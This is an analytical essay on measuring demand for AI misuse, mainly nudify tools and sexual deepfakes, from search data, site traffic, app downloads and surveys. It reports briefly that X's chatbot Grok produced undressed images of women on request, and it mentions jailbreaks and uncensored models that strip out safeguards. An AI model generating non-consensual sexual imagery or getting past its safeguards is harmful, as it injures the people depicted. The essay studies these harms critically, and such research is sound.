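# Measuring real-world demand for AI misuse from search, download and forum data

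## What demand for AI misuse is and what traces it leaves

Misuse demand is the number of people who want to use generative AI for a harmful purpose, and how strongly they want to. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The harmful purposes range from faking a nude picture of a classmate to writing malicious code. Researchers can't observe misuse demand directly, so they estimate it from indicators such as counts of searches, website visits, downloads, sales and forum requests. Most of their work concerns cybercrime and sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made sexual depictions of identifiable people). There is little public data on other kinds of misuse, such as getting help to build weapons.

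Reports often merge five things: wanting to misuse AI, looking for a tool, obtaining it, using it, and causing harm. The count for one can be many times higher or lower than the count for the next. Fewer people pay for a tool than visit its website, but one person who obtains an image model can make thousands of pictures with it.

### The tools

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and people use it through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), then run and modify the model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) notes that users can do this on a local device "without the oversight of the model developer".

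A LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a small add-on file that adapts an image or language model to a person, style or task. People can train one on a good home computer because training adjusts only small matrices added to the model's layers, not the original parameters. Many LoRAs imitate a painting style, while others reproduce a particular woman's face.

A nudify tool is a website, app or bot that uses AI to turn an ordinary photo of a person into a nude or sexual image. Using one takes no skill beyond uploading a photo. Sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, including those made with nudify tools, are called non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

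An uncensored model is an open-weight language model that never had safeguards against harmful requests or has had them removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of who makes and uses such models, notes that compressed copies run on consumer hardware. People who don't want to run a model at home can try a jailbreak, which is a prompt or other method that gets a model to answer a request it is meant to refuse. They can also buy access to dark AI, which are chatbots that sellers advertise to criminals as having no safeguards.

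### From wanting to harm

A hypothetical student, Mark, wants a fake nude picture of a woman on his course. The wish itself leaves no record, though a survey might detect it if he answered honestly.

When someone searches for a misuse tool, the company that runs the search engine logs the query, but outsiders get only aggregates, usually an index of relative interest or an estimated monthly volume. Search data also leaves out people who find tools in other ways. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, found 24 respondents who admitted making deepfake nudes of someone else. Of those, 53% had learned of their tools through a search engine, 71% through social media, and 25% from a link someone sent them (they could give more than one answer).

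When Mark clicks a result, the site's operator logs the visit, and traffic-analysis firms such as Similarweb estimate visits from outside. Some people who type the same query never click a result: a student writing an essay on deepfakes, a mother checking what her son might have found, a man who loses his nerve. Only the man was part of misuse demand, but a visit count omits all three.

If the tool is an app, Mark installs it and the store's download counter goes up by one. In Thorn's small group, 70% had used an app store, while 30% had not needed to download anything, so install counts leave out a good part of the activity. The app may then ask Mark to pay. *Dangerous by Design*, an investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, tested apps from the two big app stores and found one that produced a blurred image and asked for a paid subscription to unlock it. App stores and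 payment processors have records of who pays, and analytics firms sell estimates of the revenue. A payment is good evidence of how strongly Mark wants the picture, but it doesn't prove that he gets one. *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*, from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found advertised services that appeared not to deliver the promised nudes at all.

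If Mark's tool works, only the tool's operator sees the image being generated. Anything that happens afterwards shows up, if at all, in surveys and in reports from victims, schools and police. Of Thorn's 24 creators, 27% had never shared what they made. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which maps the technologies behind such images, counts creating them without consent as abuse in itself. By that definition, Mark does harm as soon as the image exists, but if he keeps it to himself, the woman may never know there is anything to report.

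Outsiders could settle much of this with usage logs, but they do not have them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on openness, and the average was about 41 out of 100. How people use the models after release, and with what effect, was among the areas where companies disclosed least. Other firms hold parts of the record. Ding and colleagues cite an audit in which 53 of 85 nudify websites let users sign in through Google, which gives Google a partial view that no researcher has.

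Even the developers of open-weight models can't see how people use them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that these developers may be poorly placed to track their models' impact, and recommends looking at distribution channels instead. That is sensible, but distribution channels don't record what happens after the download. Once the file is on a private computer, nobody but the owner can log what the owner does with it, and Hawkins and colleagues point out that a single download can yield a practically unlimited number of images. They also could not count models shared in private groups.

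### What people offer and what people want

Requests, downloads and purchases are closer evidence of what people want than marketplace listings or uploaded models, which show what someone offers. Offers are easy to count because they sit in public catalogues, but treating them as a measure of demand assumes that sellers know their market. That assumption can fail because uploading a model takes little effort, and one enthusiast can post hundreds that hardly anyone uses.

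The supply of uncensored models can be a poor guide to when demand for them rises. 10a Labs compared uploads of these models with the number of new software projects built on them. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, when the models became easy to install, but the big surge in uploads came only in November, so using uploads to measure demand would have dated the rise several months late. The projects are themselves offered to other users, so this is still not a count of people with bad intentions. The same study found that some accounts that repackage models do so on request, which leaves a record of demand. One had a public queue of roughly 3,000 discussions.

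Forums also differ in what they show about demand. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) contrasts MrDeepFakes, a now-closed site where creators uploaded videos of celebrities, with an anonymous image board where users mostly post requests and may name anyone as the target. The uploads reflect what creators chose to make, while in the requests users say directly what they want, though these users are people who cannot or will not make the image themselves. As tools get easier to use, fewer people need to ask, so requests could fall while demand for misuse grows.

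Supply can also create demand. 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic* reports Similarweb figures for three web domains of one nudify service. They had about 240,000 visitors, 90% of whom came from Facebook or Instagram, where the service was buying ads. The traffic data don't show how many of those roughly 216,000 people wanted such a tool before they saw an ad for one. Such advertising is common. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 ads since February 2026, which reached millions of users. But one service's 90% share should not be taken as typical of the whole trade. According to Indicator, the ads mostly promote smaller sites, while the most popular sites rely on referrals from adult websites and content creators and seem to have steady repeat customers.

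Search counts have a similar problem, because a person who taps an autocomplete suggestion adds to the count for a phrase they might never have thought of. The Tech Transparency Project recorded what the Apple and Google app stores suggested as its testers typed, and in many cases autocomplete proposed entirely new queries that led to more nudify apps.

Economists avoid part of this confusion by stating demand at a given price, which would also help here. More people would misuse AI if it were free and took two taps than if they had to pay or learn a skill, so an estimate of demand is hard to use unless it is clear which group it covers. One of Thorn's respondents, aged 18, gave the motive "Because I was dared to," and seems unlikely to have trained a model for the purpose.

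### Precision, recall and construct validity

Precision is the share of counted events that reflect misuse demand. Recall is the share of real misuse demand that the indicator counts. Both terms come from information retrieval, and Kim, Huang and Emery (2016) give the formulas in *Garbage in, Garbage Out*, a paper on collecting social-media data for health research. If a search filter catches a relevant items and b irrelevant ones, and misses c relevant ones, precision is a/(a + b) and recall is a/(a + c). A tobacco researcher who collects every post containing "smoking" will have high recall but will also collect posts about smoking ribs, which reduce precision. Narrowing the filter improves precision and usually lowers recall.

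Precision is easier to estimate, because a researcher can read a sample of what was caught. The Tech Transparency Project did roughly this with apps. It tested the top results for a set of suggestive queries and found that 18 of 46 apps in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could digitally undress a woman in a photo. An analyst who counted every app in those results as a nudify tool would be wrong about 60% of the time, or somewhat less if the testers, who used only free features, missed some.

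Measuring recall requires knowing what the filter missed. Kim and colleagues could estimate recall because they had an archive of about 4 million tobacco-related tweets to search. Their filter for e-cigarette posts had a precision above 95%, while their estimates of its recall ranged from 75% to 93% depending on what they assumed about coding errors and missing data. Misuse researchers seldom have such an archive. For example, someone who adds up visits to a list of nudify sites cannot sample visits to unlisted sites. Recall also changes through displacement, the movement of the same activity to another site, tool or channel after a ban or closure.

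Construct validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what its users say it measures. An indicator can have poor construct validity even if the data behind it are filtered perfectly. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) studies which video models people use for NCII, and its appendix states the assumption that a model's use for sexually explicit content in general correlates with its use for NCII. This may well be right. But if a model is popular for drawing fictional characters and poor at real faces, a researcher could identify every explicit video without error and still misjudge how much the model is used for NCII.

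Survey results also depend on what the question covers. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) found that 8% of American 13- to 17-year-olds had created AI-generated sexual content. Thorn's figure, from a year earlier and a slightly older group, was 2%. Some of the gap may be real growth, but some must come from the difference in questions. Thorn asked about deepfake nudes of someone else, while the later survey asked about any AI sexual content, including images of invented people and pictures teenagers made of themselves.

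### From a count to a number of people

With these terms the basic estimate fits on one line:

people = counted events × precision ÷ (recall × events per person)

Multiplying the count by precision removes the events unrelated to misuse. Dividing by recall adds the misuse events that the indicator missed, and dividing by events per person converts the number of events into a number of people.

The formula extends a method that epidemiologists use for hidden populations. In *Assessing Bias in Population Size Estimates Among Hidden Populations*, Chabata, Fearon and colleagues (2020) estimated the number of female sex workers at nine sites in Zimbabwe. They divided the number of women who had attended a health programme for sex workers by the share of sex workers in a separate survey who said they had attended. The programme gave each woman an identifier, so repeat visits counted as one person,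 and it served only female sex workers. Events per person and precision were therefore both close to one, which left recall as the only unknown. Even so, the estimate for the smallest site was 194 women, with a 95% confidence interval from 62 to 325, and the researchers suspected that most of their figures were too low. *Population Size Estimation of Men Who Have Sex with Men in Tbilisi* did the same with online data, using de-duplicated counts of website and app users and a survey of the same population. Misuse researchers usually have neither a de-duplicated count nor such a survey.

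As a hypothetical example, suppose a researcher counts 1,000,000 searches for nudify tools in a month, and 40% of them, or 400,000, were made with misuse in mind. If the count captures half of all such searches, the total is 800,000. If each person who searched with misuse in mind made eight of these searches, 100,000 people made them.

| Inputs | Estimated people |
|---|---|
| Precision 40%, recall 50%, 8 searches each | 100,000 |
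| Precision 30%, others unchanged | 75,000 |
| Recall 40%, others unchanged | 125,000 |
| 10 searches each, others unchanged | 80,000 |
| Precision 30%, recall 60%, 10 searches each | 50,000 |
| Precision 50%, recall 40%, 6 searches each | about 208,000 |

Each of these changes is modest, but together they spread the estimate over a factor of four. Real inputs can be less certain. For example, an analyst might take recall from Thorn's finding that 53% of creators had found their tools through search engines. That figure comes from 24 respondents, so the usual margin of error runs from about 33% to 73%. That range alone would put the first row's estimate between roughly 68,000 and 152,000.

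Events per person tends to get too little scrutiny. It averages people who search once out of curiosity with people who come back every night, so a small change in the number of regulars can shift it a lot. Analysts also tend to calculate it from people who searched at least once. The resulting estimate of people then covers only those who searched with misuse in mind, and omits anyone who wanted to misuse AI but never typed a query.

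## Search-engine queries

People search for things they would not admit to in a survey. *Google search data for psychological scientists* (Moon and Barlev, 2026) describes a study of the 2008 US presidential election. Regions where people searched more for racist slurs gave Barack Obama fewer votes than past results predicted, a shortfall of about 4% of the popular vote that surveys had largely missed.

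Searches for slurs are useful for measuring prejudice because few unprejudiced people type them. Searches for AI misuse tools indicate demand less reliably, since worried parents and students researching essays make them too.

### How Google builds the Trends index

The usual source is Google Trends, a free tool that shows how interest in a search term varies over time and between regions. It gives no counts. As Google explains in its FAQ, the company takes a sample of searches, divides those for the term by all searches in the same place and period, and rescales the results so that the highest is 100. Ben-Zion, Michaeli and Finkelstein (2026), in *From Search to GenAI Queries*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is:

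index(t) = 100 × [n(t) / N(t)] ÷ max(n / N)

Here n(t) is the number of searches for the term in week or month t, N(t) is the total number of searches in the region at that time, and max(n / N) is the term's highest share of searches in the period requested.

Because of the division by N, the index can fall while the number of searches rises. A hypothetical example:

| Month | Searches for the term | All searches | Share | Index |
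|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.010% | 100 |
| April | 1,200 | 15,000,000 | 0.008% | 80 |

In the example, people searched for the term 20% more often in April, but the index fell by 20% because total searches grew faster. Google's actual total is also growing. *Google Search Hits All-Time High Query Volume in Q1 2026* (AI Productivity, 2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, announced record query volume for that quarter. When the total rises, searches for a misuse tool have to rise at the same rate to keep the index level.

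Google also drops repeated searches by the same person within a short time, so the index understates the activity of people who search repeatedly in one evening. It shows a zero when too few people searched for the term. It adds random noise to protect privacy, so a rare term can show a one-off spike that reflects no real searches.

Google Trends reports only relative interest, so it can't supply the count of events needed for the previous section's formula for the number of people. In July 2025 Google (2025) announced an API that keeps the same scale across requests, whereas the website rescales each one, but the API's figures are also relative.

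### How much repeated samples differ

Google redraws its sample every day, so the same request returns different numbers on different days. Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, downloaded ten years of data on "GDP Growth" several times. The correlation between any two of three samples was between 0.50 and 0.56 for Brazil and between 0.52 and 0.66 for the United States. They propose averaging many downloads. The correlation between two averages, each of seven samples, was 0.92 for Brazil and 0.95 for the United States.

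For *Experimental Evaluation of Scale, and Patterns of Systematic Inconsistencies in Google Trends*, Behnen, Kessler and colleagues repeated identical requests for three German words over several weeks. For "sofa", a very common search, weekly values typically varied by 1.7% of their mean and hourly values by 87%. For "kurzarbeit" (short-time work), which few people had looked up before the pandemic, even monthly values varied by about 100%. Depending on the word and the time span, up to 35% of sample pairs differed significantly. Google had told the researchers that deviations should be marginal and limited to rare terms, but low search volume explained only a quarter to a half of the variation.

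Moon and Barlev suggest a quick check: counting the zeros in a series. On a scale where 1 means that downloads from different days agree perfectly, series without zeros averaged 0.95, those with up to 10% zeros averaged 0.73, and those with more than half zeros averaged 0.06, which is too low to be useful. Many misuse terms are likely to fail this check, particularly in daily data or data for a single small country. A zero means that Google withheld the figure, not that nobody searched.

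Changes in how Google produces its Trends data create breaks that look like changes in search behaviour. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) reports that the number of zeros in its dataset rose by 40% at the start of 2024. Public interest in sexual deepfakes jumped at the same time, so a comparison of 2023 with 2024 could confuse the change in method with the change in interest.

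### Keyword volumes and autocomplete

Google's Keyword Planner, a tool for people who buy search ads, comes closer to a count by showing the average number of monthly searches for a keyword and its close variants. According to Google's *About Keyword Planner forecasts*, these figures are rounded and, by default, averaged over 12 months. If people searched for a phrase 1.2 million times in one week and not at all during the rest of the year, the tool would show 100,000 searches a month.

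Behnen and colleagues note that Google shows everyone except larger advertisers a range for search volume rather than a single figure. The range can be as wide as 10,000 to 100,000, so they used another company's estimates. A range that wide makes an estimate of the number of people uncertain by a factor of ten, even before considering precision or recall.

Adding up search volumes for similar keywords can also count the same searches twice. Search Engine Land's *How to get the old Google Keyword Planner volume data* gives the example of "cat" and "cats". Keyword Planner showed 3,350,000 monthly searches for each because it had already merged the two, so adding the figures would have doubled the true total. Misuse tools go by many similar names, so an analyst who totals the volumes for a long list of spellings could easily make the same mistake.

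Autocomplete suggestions are a poor substitute for either measure. Google bases them on real searches, but it also tailors them to the user's location and search history and tries to remove any that break its policies. It is likely to remove suggestions related to sexual deepfakes, so a missing suggestion doesn't show that few people search for the phrase.

### The "Taylor Swift AI" peak

Few researchers seem to have applied search data to AI misuse, and the clearest examples concern sexual deepfakes. In *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, Puglielli and Craanen (2025) used Google Trends to show that searches for one nudify tool and similar products spiked in August 2021, when the British MP Maria Miller called for a ban on the tool. They conclude that public criticism can make such tools more popular, but they give no index values.

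That may be partly right, although many searchers were probably readers who wanted to know what Miller was talking about. Puglielli and Craanen have better evidence from June 2019, when a news article drew attention to an early nudify app. Mentions of the app on a 4chan board where people request sexual images peaked at 4,705 in the week after the article, so the publicity evidently reached some people who wanted fake nudes.

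Searches for dark AI and jailbreaks would probably be harder to interpret. People may search for an obscure criminal chatbot by name too rarely to meet Google's threshold, and "jailbreak" also means removing the restrictions on a phone.

The difficulty is clearest in January 2024, when AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift circulated online. Statista's *Interest in "Taylor Swift AI" on Google search* (2024) charts the weekly worldwide Google Trends index, which peaks in the last week of that month. The people who searched for "Taylor Swift AI" that week could have included fans who wanted to report the images, news readers, men who wanted to see the images, and men who wanted to make more. Only the last group would have been looking for a way to misuse AI.

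The height of the peak reveals little about whether would-be abusers searched more. Suppose people make 1,000 such searches in an ordinary week, 300 of them by would-be abusers, and 50,000 in the peak week. The index would rise fiftyfold whether would-be abusers made 1,000 of the peak week's searches (2%) or still only 300 (0.6%).

The ranking of countries is also hard to interpret. Statista's *Countries and regions with the highest interest in "Taylor Swift AI"* puts the United States at 100, Canada at 80 and China at 51 for the week of 21 to 27 January. These scores reflect the term's share of each country's Google searches. Ben-Zion and colleagues excluded mainland China from their study because Google is not the dominant search engine there. China's third place may therefore reflect a small and unusual group of users.

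### Separating would-be abusers from everyone else

A narrower search term could help separate would-be abusers from other searchers. Trends accepts exact phrases in quotation marks, and a minus sign excludes searches that contain a given word. An analyst could drop queries that mention the news, the law or a victim's statement, and keep those for a tool. However, a narrower term also misses some relevant searches and reduces the search volume. A term narrow enough to isolate would-be abusers may be too rare to produce anything except zeros and noise.

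One useful control is a phrase that a news reader would type and a would-be abuser would not, such as the singer's name with the word "statement". If searches for the misuse term rise and fall with searches for the control, news interest probably explains both. If searches for the misuse term stay high for months after the control has dropped back, the case that more people want the tool is stronger.

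A control term also solves the problem of the growing total. When an analyst enters two terms, a and b, in one request, Google divides both by the same total and the same maximum. These cancel, apart from sampling error and rounding:

index of a(t) ÷ index of b(t) = n of a(t) ÷ n of b(t)

The ratio shows how often people searched for the misuse term relative to the control. If people look up the control at a steady rate, a rise in the ratio means more searches for the misuse term. An advertiser's estimate of the control's search volume can turn the ratio into a rough count. If people search for the control 40,000 times a month and the misuse term has a tenth of its index, the misuse term gets about 4,000 searches a month.

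Analysts can also leave out the weeks of heavy news coverage and compare the quiet periods before and after. They have to exclude those weeks when they request the data, because Google rounds every value to a whole number relative to the peak. One enormous week can flatten the rest of the series to "<1", and deleting that week afterwards does not restore the detail. Requesting the two quiet periods separately avoids this but puts them on different scales, which analysts can link by including a control term in both requests. This method also misses some demand. The 4chan requests of 2019 suggest that some people first want a nudify tool because of the news, and leaving out those weeks removes their searches along with those of people reading about the news.

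### What search engines return

In an audit, researchers enter the queries themselves and record the results. Puglielli and Craanen of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and online abuse, tested three common terms for nudify tools on Google, Yahoo and Bing. They searched from Britain with a new account. The first 20 results of every search included at least one route to such a tool. For all three terms, Bing's top result was a nudify tool, and for one term every Bing result led to one.

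Ding and colleagues cite a similar finding by the independent researcher Genevieve Oh, who ran 6,000 Google searches on 100 public figures. When she paired a name with a word for fake videos, 99.69% of the searches returned a sexual deepfake site on the first page. They also cite a 2025 letter in which 47 US state attorneys general complained to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo that such searches produced no warnings and led directly to tools and lists of the "top" apps.

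Google promised in 2024 to remove or bury links to nudify tools. The Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar later found it lagging, according to The Fuller Project. Audits of ordinary results can miss advertising. 404 Media's *Google Search Includes Paid Promotion of "Nudify" Apps* found promoted links to such apps even though Google's ad policy forbade them. When Internet Matters tested the same three search engines in November 2025, it switched on parental controls, left out the ads and looked mainly at the first page, so its results are not directly comparable with ISD's.

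These audits measure how easy the tools are to find, and their results don't depend on how many people search. They still help in interpreting search counts, because ease of discovery affects how often each person searches. If a tool is the top result, one search is enough. If Google ranks the links low, a determined user may try five phrases, and the number of searches could rise while fewer people find anything. Google Trends would also miss anyone who used Bing instead after learning that the tools were easier to find there.

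### Whether people now ask chatbots instead

Search data will lose coverage if people take their questions to chatbots. Physics offers a useful comparison, because students have to learn the same material every year. Ben-Zion and colleagues compared Trends data for the academic years 2022–23 and 2024–25:

| Topic | Worldwide | United States | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy | −28% | −3% | −46% |
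| Newton's laws of motion | −40% | −36% | −40% |
| Electric charge | −26% | −11% | −35% |
| Electric field | −26% | +7% | 0% |

Worldwide, searches for these topics still rose and fell with the academic year, which suggests that students kept studying physics but looked things up elsewhere.

Growth in Google's total searches could account for part of the decline. If all searches rose by 40%, the index for a topic searched as often as before would fall by 29%. But that growth would lower the index for every topic in a country by the same proportion, and in the United States the index for Newton's laws fell by 36% while the index for kinetic energy barely changed. Ben-Zion and colleagues also checked Wikipedia, which publishes actual counts of page views. Views of the article on kinetic energy fell by 24% in English and 56% in Spanish. These declines are evidence that people's habits changed,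 although some of those readers may still have searched on Google and stopped at the AI summary above the links.

Studies of individual users show the switch more directly. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Nicolas Padilla and colleagues followed 2,041 Americans who took up chatbots in 2022 and 2023. Their searching did not change for about 20 weeks, then fell by 21.7%. A later study of US households, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), found that search activity was about 39% below its earlier level by weeks 20 to 30. Google says in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that its AI summaries lead people to search more. Both can be true, since chatbot users may search less while Google's total still grows.

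How far this applies to misuse depends on what people are looking for. In Padilla's data, searches containing words like "how" and "why" fell sharply, while searches for a website by name held steady. People who want help with malicious code can ask a jailbroken or uncensored model instead of searching. But those looking for a nudify site mostly need its address, which a mainstream chatbot is likely to refuse to give. Searches for nudify tools have therefore probably held up better than searches for kinetic energy.

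General-purpose chatbots have made some searches for nudify tools unnecessary. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos, and Ding and colleagues cite a rate of more than 6,700 images an hour. If a fifth of the searches by would-be abusers moved to chatbots, an analyst who kept using the old recall figure would report a 20% fall in misuse demand even though demand had not changed.

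## Website visits and app downloads

Website visits and app downloads are reported as absolute numbers, unlike the Google Trends index, so people usually cite them to describe the size of the nudify trade. Nearly all of these figures are estimates from commercial analytics firms, and they depend heavily on which sites or apps the researchers included.

### How analytics firms estimate visits

Firms such as Similarweb estimate a site's visits from a panel of people whose browser extensions or apps report which sites they open. The firms add data from sources such as internet providers and site owners who share their statistics, then use a model to scale up to the whole population. Similarweb labels a site's figures as estimated unless the owner connects a Google Analytics account, which records visits directly. Nudify operators have little reason to connect an account, though many of them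 probably have exact counts. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of 181 websites, found Google's tool for managing tracking code on 93 of them.

In its simplest form, the scaling works like this:

estimated visits = visits by panel members × (all internet users ÷ panel members)

If the panel contained one in every 1,000 internet users, a site with 4 million visits a month would show up about 4,000 times in the panel's data, and chance alone would typically shift the estimate by less than 2%. A site with 4,000 visits would show up about four times, with a typical error of 50%. The smallest site in Puglielli and Craanen's 2025 study had 375 visits a month, and a panel of this size would miss it in most months. Real models are more elaborate, but their estimates for small sites have the same problem. ISD got no traffic data for 21 of its 181 sites.

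A bigger panel would reduce that error but would not remove bias. Chrome turns extensions off in private windows by default, and many people would open a nudify site in a private window, so the panel would miss those visits. Calibrating the model against news sites or shops would not correct the gap, because people rarely hide their visits to those. Automated visits could inflate the estimate if the firm fails to filter them out.

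There seem to be no published tests of how accurate these estimates are for nudify sites, so nobody can say which error is larger. ISD calls Similarweb's figures "modelled approximations" and treats them as a guide to scale and proportion. ISD is more cautious about figures for single countries. Similarweb attributed 3.1 million visits over three months to the United Kingdom, but visitors using a VPN can appear to be in another country.

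### Visits and unique visitors

A visit is one session on a site. A unique visitor is a browser or device that opened the site at least once in the measurement period, usually a month. Someone who opens the site on ten evenings in that period makes ten visits but counts as one unique visitor, or as two if they use both a phone and a laptop.

Counting unique visitors removes repeat visits to one site but not the overlap between sites. If 1,000 people each try four sites, the sites' unique visitors add up to 4,000. These totals have been mistaken for numbers of people since the first large count. *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a report for the network-analysis firm Graphika, found that 34 providers of such images had received over 24 million unique visitors. Fortune (2023) reported this as "24 million people" in a single month.

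The true number of people must have been lower, and there are reasons to think it was much lower. According to ISD, nudify sites typically give new users between one and five free images and then ask for money, so anyone who doesn't want to pay has a good reason to move on to the next site. When ISD examined 28 of the sites closely, it also found at least 12 clusters of domains that shared an icon file, which suggests that many sites have the same operators. One site's pricing page sent users to a different site, so someone who clicked through to buy credits would have been counted as a unique visitor to both.

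Advertising adds more overlap. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a later Graphika report by Patane, describes Facebook ads that led to an intermediary page, which redirected people to the real service. If a researcher's list contains both domains, one person who clicks an ad can be counted as two unique visitors.

### ISD's two counts

ISD has counted traffic to nudify sites twice, less than a year apart. The totals were 20.7 million and 40.1 million, but they don't necessarily show that traffic almost doubled.

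| | First count | Second count |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May 2025 | Monthly average, December 2025 to March 2026 |
| Sites | 31 | 181, with no traffic data for 21 |
| Total | 20.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Unit | Visits | Unique visitors |
| Busiest site | Almost 4 million | Over 9 million |
| How ISD found the sites | Similarweb's "similar sites" function, starting from known tools | Search engines and links in social-media posts |

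The totals can't support that claim because both the list and the unit changed. The first unit also isn't entirely clear, since Puglielli and Craanen call it "unique visits" in their summary and "monthly visits" in their methods.

The two changes distort the comparison in opposite directions. Adding 150 sites raises the total even if nobody's behaviour changes, while switching from visits to unique visitors lowers it by an amount that depends on how often each visitor returns. ISD's ten busiest sites received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month, while all 181 sites had 40.1 million unique visitors. Each unique visitor to those ten sites therefore made at least 1.3 visits a month on average.

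ISD's figures are consistent with both no growth and a near tripling of traffic. Suppose every site had 1.5 visits per unique visitor, and the original 31 sites are all on the second list. Those 31 sites' 20.7 million visits in May 2025 came from 13.8 million unique visitors. If the other 150 sites already had 26.3 million unique visitors that month, the combined total was already 40.1 million and there was no growth. If the other 150 had hardly any traffic then, total traffic nearly tripled, from 20.7 million visits to the roughly 60 million made by the 40.1 million unique visitors in the second count.

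ISD's second count also covered different kinds of site. It included face-swap sites, image editors, clothes-changing tools and video generators if ISD's reviewers confirmed that they could make sexualised images from an uploaded photo. Many people use some of these sites for other purposes. Indicator reported a little over 10 million visits in October 2025 to ten of the top nudify sites it tracks, while ISD's top ten had more than five times as many a couple of months later. Traffic is unlikely to have grown fivefold that quickly, so the gap is probably due to ISD's top ten including sites that Indicator's did not, some of them with many users who weren't seeking sexualised images.

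Indicator's figure is more useful for measuring growth because it compares the same ten sites over time. Their traffic was only 4% higher than six months before. One often-reported service had 1.98 million visits to its main domain, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. If that service is one of the ten, it gained about a million visits while the whole group gained around 400,000, so the other nine together lost traffic. In that case, people were mostly changing sites, and an analyst who followed only that service would have wrongly reported that demand had doubled.

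A fixed list of sites can also bias estimates of growth. If researchers choose the sites at the start of the period, they miss those that open later and underestimate growth. If they choose today's top sites and look back, they overestimate it because they have selected sites that succeeded. The safest approach is to report results for both a fixed list and an updated one, using the same unit and the same definition of a nudify site.

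### Turning visits into revenue

In *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025), Indicator estimated that nudify websites may earn up to $36 million a year. Mantzarlis and the lead author, Santiago Lakatos, reviewed 85 sites by hand and collected more data on them from third-party platforms. They believed theirs was the first estimate of the sites' total revenue.

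An estimate of revenue from traffic has to rest on something like this:

revenue = visits × share of visits that end in a payment × average payment

Other published figures show roughly what these inputs would have to be. At the subscription prices ISD later found, $9.99 to $19.99 a month, earning $36 million a year ($3 million a month) would take between 150,000 and 300,000 payments a month. The table uses ISD's figure of 20.7 million monthly visits, from two months before Indicator's article, as a stand-in for traffic. It is a reconstruction, not Indicator's own calculation.

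| Share of visits that end in a payment | Yearly revenue at $10 per payment | Yearly revenue at $20 per payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $12 million | $25 million |
| 1% | $25 million | $50 million |
| 1.5% | $37 million | $75 million |

The $36 million figure is plausible if about one visit in 100 ends in a payment, but it changes in direct proportion to that share, which outsiders can't observe. A rate borrowed from ordinary online shops could be far too high, because many visitors to nudify sites want only the free images, or far too low, because the sites also seem to have regulars who pay every month.

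The average payment is also uncertain. ISD found bundles of credits from $9.99 to $49.99, and someone who buys one may not pay again for months. A yearly total also depends on the sites staying in business, and seven of the 85 were offline by the time Indicator published. On the other hand, the estimate covers only websites, not apps or Telegram bots.

One operator says its affiliate programme, which pays outsiders for sending customers, has paid over $2.6 million in commissions at up to 40% of revenue. If that is true, affiliates alone have brought this one service at least $6.5 million since the programme began. As a rough check, that would make tens of millions of dollars a year for the whole trade quite believable. But Patane could not verify the claim, and the operator has a reason to exaggerate, because a high figure helps recruit affiliates.

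### App downloads

Apple publishes no download counts, and Google Play shows only broad brackets such as "10 million+". Analytics firms estimate downloads with models, typically based on an app's position in the store's charts and on figures that some developers share. The Tech Transparency Project took the totals for all three of its 2026 counts from one such firm, AppMagic, so any error in AppMagic's model affects all three.

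| Count | Apps | Downloads | Revenue | Revenue per download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 55 on Google Play, 47 on Apple's store | 705 million | $117 million | $0.17 |
| April 2026 | 20 on Google Play, 18 on Apple's store | 483 million | $122 million | $0.25 |
| October 2026 | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | $0.71 |

The January app numbers count store listings and come from a press release, Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps operating across the App Store* reports that 38 apps were in both stores, so the listings represent 64 different apps.

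The Tech Transparency Project's download total was 222 million lower in April than in January because it tested a different and smaller set of apps. These are lifetime totals, so they can't fall for the same set of apps. The elevenfold rise from April to October has much the same cause.

In April the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's and Google's app stores for seven terms and tested the first ten results. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), it searched for 14 terms and tested the first 15 results. By then both stores had blocked the four most explicit terms, and Apple had blocked a fifth. Most of the remaining terms describe ordinary products such as photo editors, video generators and virtual fitting rooms. Searching for these products brings up some of the most popular apps in the store.

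The averages fit this explanation, as downloads per app rose from about 13 million in April to 41 million in October, and revenue per app from about $3 million to $29 million. The definition was also broad, since the October tally included apps that could put a woman in a bikini or lingerie but not necessarily show her nude, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026).

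The total of 5.5 billion downloads, about two for every three people alive, appears to include every install of every app on the list, whatever the person wanted it for. Someone who installed a photo editor years ago to brighten holiday pictures would be counted if the app can now undress people in photos. The total would also stay the same if the developer removed that ability. The Tech Transparency Project found two apps that produced topless images in January but nothing more revealing than a bikini by April, and their lifetime counts still included everyone who had ever installed them.

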